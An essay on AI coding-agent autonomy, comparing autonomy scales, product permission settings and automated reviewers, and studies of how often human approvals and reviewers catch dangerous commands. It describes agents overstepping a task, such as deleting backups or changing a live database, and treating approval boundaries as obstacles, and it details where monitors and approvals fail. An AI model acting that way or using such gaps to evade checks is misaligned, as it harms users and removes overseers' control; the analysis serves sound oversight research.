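# How much autonomy to give AI agents: full control or supervised work

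## Autonomy, capability and permission: what is being decided

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. It can run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Companies now use agents to write software and do office work, and whoever sets one up has to decide what it may do without asking. Some people would let agents use every power their users have. Others would keep people supervising, which includes directing, watching, checking, stopping and correcting an agent. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how often agents go wrong and how often anyone notices in time, and partly about words. Researchers use "autonomy" in at least two senses, and the settings that agent makers offer match neither exactly.

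Suppose a small company's web shop has product pages that load slowly because the database behind them is slow. An engineer gives a coding agent only one instruction, "make it faster." The agent can read the shop's code, edit files and run the tests. Through the engineer's login, it can also change the live database, which holds customers' orders, and delete the backups.

An agent doing only what the engineer asked could plausibly end up taking all of these actions in one afternoon. A missing index (a lookup table that saves the database from scanning every row) is a common cause of slowness, and customers see no improvement until someone adds the index to the live database. Backups take up disk space, and a database that runs out of disk space can stop working.

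### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot read or change a file by itself. An ordinary program gives it a list of available tools and carries out the tool requests in its output. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the handbook for that company's coding agent, describes a loop in which the program calls the model, performs the actions that the output indicates, and repeats these steps until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

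In the web shop, the model's first output might be a request to open the file that holds the database queries. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the running text of the session and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a command that lists the slowest queries, and the program adds the list to the text. A few rounds later the model proposes an edit. The program makes the edit and runs the tests, one test fails, and the error message goes into the text as well. A long task can go through hundreds of rounds. The text has to fit within a fixed limit, the context window, so on long jobs Codex summarises the older material and drops what seems less relevant, and this matters for permissions.

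In this loop, the model requests an action, and the program can carry out the request at once, refuse it, show it to a person and wait, or pass it to a second model for a verdict. The main model is the same in every case. Most decisions about autonomy are about how the program should handle these requests.

It makes sense to distinguish an agent's capability, which is what it can do, from its autonomy, which is how much it may do without a person deciding or approving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers should treat autonomy as "a deliberate design decision" rather than an automatic result of better models. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, and even a weak agent has a lot if it runs a narrow task in the background unsupervised.

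They also separate out agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs calculations all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. The distinction is useful in the web shop, where the engineer could withhold the password to the live database or leave it in place and require an approval prompt (a request from the agent for a person's permission before one action). With an approval prompt, a single careless "yes" could damage the orders, which can't happen if the agent has no password.

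Capability and autonomy are not fully independent in practice, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that one can influence the other. A weak agent with generous permissions gets stuck and has to ask for help. Their proposed method for measuring autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation, shows how hard the two are to separate. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is assigned the highest level of autonomy. If it falls short, a standby user starts approving and rejecting its actions, then giving feedback, and so on until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This procedure measures the least supervision an agent needs to succeed, which reflects its capability more than anyone's choice about its permissions. The web shop's agent might easily pass without help, but its owner might still want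 it to ask for approval.

### Two scales that disagree

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the five levels of their scale by the role left to the user. The differences are easiest to see when the same database job is run at each level.

As an operator, the engineer investigates and plans. The agent suggests a query or explains a file when she asks, and executes nothing until she approves. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent. It drafts a plan and she edits it directly, keeps the live database for herself, and hands over the code changes. She can take over the agent's part at any time. As a consultant, she lets the agent plan and carry out the work over a long stretch, and steers it by sending messages. The agent asks for her preferences and expert knowledge, such as whether the shop can tolerate ten minutes offline on a Sunday. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when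 it meets a problem it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, or needs her sign-off for a consequential action. As an observer, she can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The word "approver" can mislead. It refers to the second-highest level of autonomy, because the approver sees only a few requests. An engineer who has to approve every command is much lower on the scale, somewhere near the operator.

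Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), instead measure how much control over the running program passes from people to the model. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when a website displays a summary. At the second, the output selects between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, the model chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth it also controls whether the program continues to another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They call a system at this level a fully autonomous agent and argue that nobody should build one.

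On this second scale, the web shop's agent belongs at or very near the top because it mostly writes and runs new code. It stays there even if the engineer approves each command, since the levels describe the program's structure and none of them corresponds to human approval. On the scale of user roles, the same agent can sit anywhere from operator to observer, depending on a setting the engineer can change in a second.

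A system can also have high autonomy by Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition and low autonomy by Mitchell and colleagues'. Suppose the shop has a small script that sends the day's error log to a model every night and saves a summary that no one checks. Its autonomy is high by the first definition because the user is at most an observer, but it is at the lowest level by the second because the summary determines nothing.

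Mitchell and colleagues' levels show what could happen if everyone stopped paying attention. The user's role is more useful for deciding how much autonomy to grant, because somebody chooses it each time an agent starts work. Neither scale gives a workable definition of "full autonomy", since the top of one describes nearly every coding agent on sale and the top of the other excludes any agent that its user can still correct with a message. A more workable definition, between these two, is that the agent acts with all the access its user has and nobody approves or reviews its steps. People also call this full control or full access. Limited autonomy means that the agent works alone inside set bounds and a person decides what lies outside them.

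Neither scale deals well with numbers of agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a July essay for software engineers, complains that debates about autonomy usually confuse how far a single agent may go with how well a person can coordinate many. He is referring to a popular ranking by the programmer Steve Yegge, which uses a single scale from no AI to building your own system for directing a fleet of agents. Osmani would use two axes. The web shop's engineer could run one agent overnight with full access, which is high on the first axis and at the bottom of the second. Or she could run six at once, one per slow page, each in its own copy of the code and each stopping to ask before every command. Each of the six would have little autonomy, but she may supervise them worse than she would supervise one, because she has to handle prompts from all six. Osmani also points out that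 agents working on overlapping parts of a job produce conflicting edits and make the same decision twice, whatever their permissions.

### The settings that products offer

Makers of coding agents have reduced these decisions to a short list of settings. The names differ between companies, but the choices are much the same, and the web shop example shows what each means in practice.

| Setting | What the agent does in the web shop without asking | What happens to everything else |
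|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads the code and reports the likely cause | It cannot change files |
| Ask each time | Reads the code | It stops for approval before most edits and commands |
| Plan first | Reads, explores and writes a plan | Edits wait until the engineer approves the plan |
| Sandbox | Edits files and runs tests inside the project folder | It asks before using the internet or leaving the folder |
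| Automated reviewer | Edits project files, and runs whatever commands the reviewer allows | The reviewer blocks it, and the agent looks for another way or asks |
| Full access | All of it, including the live database and the backups | Almost nothing is left over |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

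Approval and access are separate controls, so the rows do not really form a single scale. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. Users can combine them. OpenAI's Codex has the same two controls. In its configuration guide, OpenAI defines full access as the loosest setting of each, with the sandbox set to "danger-full-access" and the approval policy set to "never".

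Planning first is also a less fixed level of autonomy than it looks. When Claude Code presents a plan, the engineer can open it in a text editor and rewrite it, which makes her a collaborator in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's terms. But her approval ends the planning stage, and she then has to choose whether to approve each edit manually or switch to the automated reviewer. Depending on that choice, approving the same database plan can lead to forty more questions or hardly any.

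Even full access has a few exceptions. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks, but rules that forbid a particular tool or command still apply in it. The program also still prompts the user before certain dangerous deletions, unless the user turns that prompt off as well.

The automated reviewer is the newest setting and the hardest to classify. In Claude Code, where Anthropic calls it auto mode, ordinary edits inside the project folder go straight through. So do actions that only read, except that the user is asked the first time the agent reads outside that folder. Rules the user wrote in advance settle some other cases. Most of the remaining actions, chiefly shell commands and network use, go to the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes what the tools returned so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot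 influence the reviewer directly. By default, it blocks actions such as changes to production systems (the live systems that real customers or staff depend on), mass deletion of cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. In the web shop, the rewritten query would therefore go through, and the reviewer should block both the new index on the live database and the deletion of the backups, provided it recognises what those actions are.

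The engineer can lift some of these blocks by typing her permission into the conversation, but she has to be specific. In Anthropic's example, telling the agent that it can "force-push" (overwrite shared code history) doesn't lift the block unless she names the branch. She can also prohibit actions this way. If she types "don't touch the live database", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block. However, the reviewer rereads her words in the session's text at every check rather than storing them as a rule, so the prohibition can be lost when the program condenses a long session. For a guarantee, Anthropic advises writing a rule that forbids the action outright.

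OpenAI has an equivalent for Codex. It explained on its alignment blog in April 2026 that the main agent exists to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, so a separate agent with a narrower job should decide whether to let the action through. In the documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it opens no new folders and turns on no network access. That is correct about what the agent can reach, but it slightly understates the change in autonomy. If autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person deciding, then replacing the person with a model raises it, even if the sandbox stays the same. Whether the swap makes the work more dangerous depends on how well such reviewers perform compared with the people they replace.

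### What the defaults are now

Many people never change a product's settings, so its defaults matter a good deal. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) described a default in which users approve commands and file changes before they happen, with auto mode as an alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the automated reviewer instead. Hall's *PSA* (2026), a notice on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, reported the switch that day. Enterprise customers and those who reach the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

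On October 22 Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans during the following week, extending it beyond programming tools. According to the current documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, on every plan and with every provider. By November 23, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) was describing it as the default on every plan.

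Users who had already chosen a default other than auto mode generally keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in the mode that asks for approval. In the newest versions, runs that a script launches with nobody at the keyboard also start in that mode, and the program refuses any action that needs approval unless a developer has arranged another way to grant it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the index on the shop's live database.

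OpenAI has changed less. A May 2026 version of its *Agent approvals & security* gives the defaults for Codex on a user's own machine as no network access and permission to write only in the active workspace. Codex asks the user for approval to go further. The desktop app still worked this way in September. OpenAI's guide recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users who want Auto-review or full access must first enable them in the settings, which adds them to the menu without selecting them. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), a November 18 post by an OpenAI engineer, also presents the file and network limits as under the user's control.

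The two defaults rely on different safeguards, so they may not show that Anthropic now trusts its agent more than OpenAI does. Codex by default runs routine commands inside the project folder without review by a person or model, and relies on the sandbox to contain mistakes. Claude Code sends most shell commands to a reviewer, and users can add a sandbox. For the web shop, the two defaults lead to rather similar results. Codex would have to ask the engineer before connecting to a live database over the network. Claude Code's reviewer should block the change, and the agent would then look for a safer route or ask her. Codex's safeguard depends on the engineer reading the approval prompt properly, while Claude Code's depends on the reviewer recognising that the database is live.

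### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about supervision often ask whether there is a "human in the loop", meaning the loop of action and result described above. A person in the loop has to act before the agent can continue, for example by approving the command that adds the index. A person on the loop lets the agent proceed but can intervene. A person out of the loop sets the task and collects the result.

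"On the loop" has more than one meaning. In older writing about automation, especially weapons, it describes someone who watches a system run and can step in to stop it. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, uses it for something closer to engineering. He separates a "why loop", in which people decide what they want and judge whether they got it, from a "how loop", in which code gets written and tested. People outside the loop keep the why loop and leave the how loop to agents. People in the loop inspect the code itself, line by line if necessary, and he thinks they become a bottleneck because agents write faster than anyone can read. People on the loop build and maintain the specifications, quality checks and guidance that govern how the agent works, which he collectively calls the harness.

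Suppose the agent's new query is quick but returns sold-out products. An engineer in the loop corrects the query or tells the agent to. An engineer on the loop, in Morris's sense, adds a test that fails whenever a sold-out product appears, then lets the agent try again. She has supervised the work even if she never reads the query, and the test will catch the same mistake next month. But the test can't stop a deletion that is already running. In the older sense of "on the loop", she could stop the deletion, but she wouldn't leave behind a lasting improvement. A team can want both abilities, so readers need to know which sense a writer means.

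Morris expects that for standard, frequently repeated work, being on the loop will come to look much like being out of the loop, as agents begin to propose improvements to their own harness and people start approving some of them automatically. The two sides disagree about how far to let this go, and how soon. Supporters of full autonomy would give an agent all the access its user has, including to the live database and backups, and would not have people approve or review its steps. Supporters of limited autonomy would have agents do most of the work alone within set bounds. A person would decide anything outside those bounds and could still check, stop and correct the rest.

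## Supervision: what people do, and how much an approval catches

Approving commands is the most visible part of supervising a coding agent, and much of the argument about autonomy is about it, but it is a small part of what supervisors do. The web shop's engineer also supervises the agent when she decides beforehand that it must stay out of the live database, and when she opens the shop afterwards to look for sold-out products. How well people do these jobs varies a lot, and the worst results so far are for approving commands.

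### What supervisors spend their effort on

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents. Each developer brought a task from a real project and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the work. The researchers derived seven stages of supervision from the diagrams and recordings.

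In the web shop, the engineer first plans the task by writing down what she wants, what would count as done and what the agent must leave alone. While the agent runs, she can monitor its reasoning and commands, or she can wait, which for the developers in the study might mean planning another task or watching YouTube. When the agent finishes, she reviews the result by running tests, reading the changed code and clicking through the shop. If something is wrong, she either teaches the agent by sending it a correction or fixes the problem by hand, and then reviews again. Sometimes she finishes by updating reusable guidance, such as an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of its next task.

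This scheme builds on an older one by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Sheridan's operator plans what should happen, then teaches the machine by translating the plan into commands it can execute. A coding agent accepts ordinary language, so the plan serves as the instruction, and teaching moves to the end, as correction. Sheridan treated checking the outcome as part of monitoring, but the developers saw it as separate work because an agent produces a large finished piece of work that someone then has to understand. Developers also write their lessons into files for the agent, while Sheridan's supervisor kept them in memory.

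Nothing in Sheridan's model corresponds to waiting, which also fits poorly with the idea that supervising means watching. One developer said he read the agent's output for a while, went to do something else, and stopped the agent if things looked wrong when he came back. An agent with access to the live database could make many changes while he was away.

Approving single commands presumably falls under monitoring, since it isn't one of the seven stages itself. Developers don't seem to discuss monitoring much. Park and colleagues also studied 102 long Reddit threads from the summer of 2026, and in the first 30 they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Review accounted for 366, reusable guidance for 230, planning for 204 and monitoring for 73. These counts measure what people discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time, and the researchers had picked threads rich in such material.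 But the comments describe a deliberate move away from watching the agent. One developer recommended a one-line definition of done, in which a given test passes and nothing outside a given file changes, so that anything else the agent tries is out of bounds. Others had a second agent review the first one's work, or installed hooks, which are small programs that run after every edit whether or not the model rates them as relevant. Morris would call most of this being "on the loop".

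The study has limits. Forty minutes is short for a software task, and the participants had seen Sheridan's five stages before they drew their own. The study also didn't measure which stage catches the most mistakes, so its results don't show where the engineer should spend a spare half hour.

### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of the company's own usage data, shows how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. If people were simply losing interest in supervising, they should also have interrupted the agent less. They interrupted it more. Users with around ten sessions broke in on 5% of turns, and experienced users on around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment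 the agent starts working until it stops.)

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because interrupting an agent partly substitutes for approving each step. If an engineer has approval prompts on and dislikes a proposed command, she can refuse it without interrupting, because the agent has already stopped to ask. With auto-approval on, the agent keeps going, and she has to interrupt it to change course. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when needed, and concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

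Interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller shares came from users who had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. These users were mostly steering the agent, and stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed. With auto-approval on, an interruption can also come too late to prevent harm, such as after the agent has deleted the backups.

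The same two curves could have other explanations. Each curve averages over users with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day, and such heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users started with prompts whatever their preference. It also warns that software is unusually easy to check. A lawyer supervising an agent that drafts contracts, for example, can't run a test suite on them.

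Claude Code initiated some of the supervision in these data. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action. These stops are useful if they come at the right moments, which the study couldn't establish.

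Anthropic uses the same data to argue that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that more capable models weren't the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

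The overhang is probably real for getting tasks finished, and models have improved a good deal since, but its implications are less clear. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the claim rests on a tiny, ambitious minority of uses. More importantly, an owner can have good reason to keep such a gap, because success rates describe the usual outcome, not the unusual ones that cause serious damage.

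Anthropic's one firm policy conclusion is that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it benefits if regulators agree, but independent surveys suggest the same.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They distinguish between reviewing the code an agent has written and reviewing the actions it proposes while working. Reading a password file or deleting a backup may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review could miss it.

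About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the developers who reviewed code less carefully. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, so how carefully developers reviewed code was almost no help in predicting how carefully they reviewed actions.

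The 61% can overstate how careless developers are, because it counts anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without looking closely. A developer who studies every deletion but approves every web request without checking would be included. For a single type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools, which is roughly the order one would hope for. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is also often sensible.

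A more troubling finding is that developers who knew of incidents reviewed agents' actions less closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents lowered the odds ratio only from 3.0 to 2.8, so heavier use probably explains little of the difference. The group that knew of no incidents had just 46 people, and a single survey can't show which came first. People who know the risks may also have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people would read prompts carefully if they were told what can go wrong.

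Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treated particular activities.

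"Testing" and "debugging" can each cover both a weekend project and a payment system, so the survey doesn't quite show that people set autonomy by temperament and ignore the stakes. But developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven action types. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. If approval prompts were working as a backstop for autonomous agents, these developers should review requests more closely.

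Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was nevertheless the safeguard developers reported most often (63%), while only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to review.

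Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, developers most often wanted agents that get the work right (66% of 175 answers), but 59% wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These developers were willing to stop approving the agent's actions if they could limit what it could touch, see what it had done and undo it.

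These answers are all self-reported, and the 203 respondents are not a random sample of developers. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, then screened out nearly two thirds of the submissions, many of them for implausibly fast completion. A second survey gives a similar picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. And 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents mid-task, which fits Anthropic's picture of people supervising by other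 means.

### Approval fatigue

These developers are describing what is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic defined it in March as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. The researchers warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, and that a product shouldn't treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

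Many people respond by getting rid of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

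When a setting requires approval for every command, users read some requests carefully, skim others, set blanket rules that approve some automatically, or turn the prompts off. How much protection the setting gives depends on the mix of these behaviors.

### What 1,053 testers caught

How careful people say they are is a poor measure of what they would stop. Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode included an experiment that directly measured what people stop. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving did no damage. Anthropic then tested the automated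 reviewer on the same commands.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the reviewer both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
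|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command has to get past both the reviewer and a person, the reviewer stops 937 and the person stops 6 more, for a total of 943. Adding the person raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Part of the reason is that the reviewer leaves little to find, but people also did worse on the commands it missed, where they could have helped most. They rejected about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If the two made their mistakes independently, the testers should have found about 16 of the 116 missed commands, but they found 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and models tend to mistake the same commands for harmless ones. If so, human approval is less useful as a second check than it would be if people missed different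 commands.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the reviewer in place. They might do better, since they would see far fewer prompts. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if people caught 17% of what the reviewer missed, they and the reviewer together would catch only about 91% of the dangerous commands.

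The order of the checks matters much more. In the calculation, either the person or the reviewer can stop a command. If the person can overrule the reviewer, a command stops only when both object, which happened 137 times (13%) in this experiment. Claude Code partly works this way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user, and a user can often approve an action that the reviewer has refused. People may well be more alert after a refusal than during routine prompts, but the experiment didn't test that. The 89% is the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer refuses when it first sees them, and whether those commands then run can depend on the person.

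### How far to trust the experiment

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so chance hardly matters. The doubts are about the study's setting and who ran it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, makes the reviewer, and published these figures in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. A company in that position can get a flattering result without cheating by choosing a favourable comparison, and the term "clearly dangerous" is loose enough to leave room for that.

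The testers also had nothing at stake, since they were working on code that wasn't theirs in an environment built for the study. The web shop's engineer would probably recognise the name of the folder that holds her backups, and she would have to explain their loss to the owner. A hired tester can't know which folders matter and has no particular reason to care. However, people may be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic called the testers professionals. On balance, the setting probably made people look worse than they are on their own projects.

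How much worse is unknown, but the gap is large. If ownership and real stakes tripled the rate at which people catch dangerous commands, from 13.6% to 41%, it would still be less than half the reviewer's rate. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that people miss most of the dangerous commands that reach them this way, but the 13.6% figure itself shouldn't be applied to any real team.

Some of the fall in the catch rate over a session, from 17% to 5%, may reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous command at random, and a tester who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads. Even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, testers let through about five dangerous commands in six, so something other than fatigue must explain most of the misses.

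A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its reviewer refused harmless commands in these sessions. It offers indirect evidence that the refusals are tolerable. For example, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal.

Data from people working on their own projects weakly support the experiment's result. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

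The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, responded the next day. He readily believed that the reviewer works better than constant approvals. But he pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands would still get through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about resisting hidden instructions. He preferred agents that can't reach anything harmful.

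### Why people reject plans and not prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which makes them thirteen times as likely to reject a plan as a permission prompt.

Neither the 3% rejection rate for commands nor the 39% rate for plans measures how many dangers people catch. Nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless, so a flawless supervisor might reject even fewer than 3%, and the low rate doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rate doesn't prove vigilance either, because refusing a plan often just means "do it differently" and takes only a sentence of typing. The contrast does suggest that people still exercise judgement when the question is one they can answer.

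In the web shop, a plan might propose to rewrite the slow query, add an index to the live orders table and delete old backups to free disk space. The engineer can quickly see what is wrong with the last item, and she reads the plan before the agent starts, when she expects to make decisions. If the agent asked for permission at each step instead, the same deletion might be the thirty-first request of the afternoon, shown as a command with a file path and a couple of options, and arrive while she is thinking about something else.

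Even an attentive reader can't always tell what a command will do before approving it. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues describe a routine clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do.

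If unreadable prompts are a large part of the problem, people should do better when requests are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions and described each in ordinary words, with the amount or recipient. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

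That is more than four times the testers' 13.6%, but the two tests differed in several ways. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 requests, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect it, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command among dozens of good ones. Eighteen decisions in about eleven minutes is also too few to wear many people down. Overreach is also less serious than a dangerous command. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Because wording, frequency and severity all changed at once, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each. It does show that people have no fixed catch rate, and that the rate depends heavily on what they are asked.

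Neither of the easy fixes tried in Yan's other two groups led people to block more overreach. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions itself and passed on only the ten that needed a decision, including all seven cases of overreach. People still approved 46% of the overreach, against 40% in the group that saw everything. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action. They approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about and blocked only about 40% of it overall.

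### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people, if they are bad at approving actions one at a time, can make up for it by checking the result. In the study, 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the visible checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

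They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands, but the tasks are too different for a real comparison. These participants missed most of the defects even though they knew that checking the code was their job and could take their time, run their own examples and reread the requirements. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The engineer's feeling that she has looked carefully enough may therefore not be a reliable sign that she has.

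Success was more closely related to programming skill and time spent. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so taking twice as long wouldn't necessarily double the success rate.

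Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of eleven when one correct task came in between. Those eleven attempts came from six people, so the exact figure means little. Still, the pattern fits what people told the same researchers in interviews, that an obvious mistake gets them checking again. Good agents make few obvious mistakes, so the people supervising them may have little to prompt them to check.

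Engineers can choose when to review an agent's work and can use tests to help, which is a large advantage over approving actions beforehand. The drawback is equally large, because review comes after the agent has acted. A faulty query can wait for a careful review the next morning, but the deletion of backups has to be caught before it happens. The poor results for approval prompts therefore weaken the case for supervision most when an action is irreversible, because those actions most need a check beforehand.

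The experiments are strong evidence against asking people to approve every command and counting their approval as protection, and they suggest that a good automated reviewer should replace most of those requests. They don't show that people plan badly, set poor limits or can't correct an agent that has misunderstood them. In the North Carolina State survey, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run something risky.

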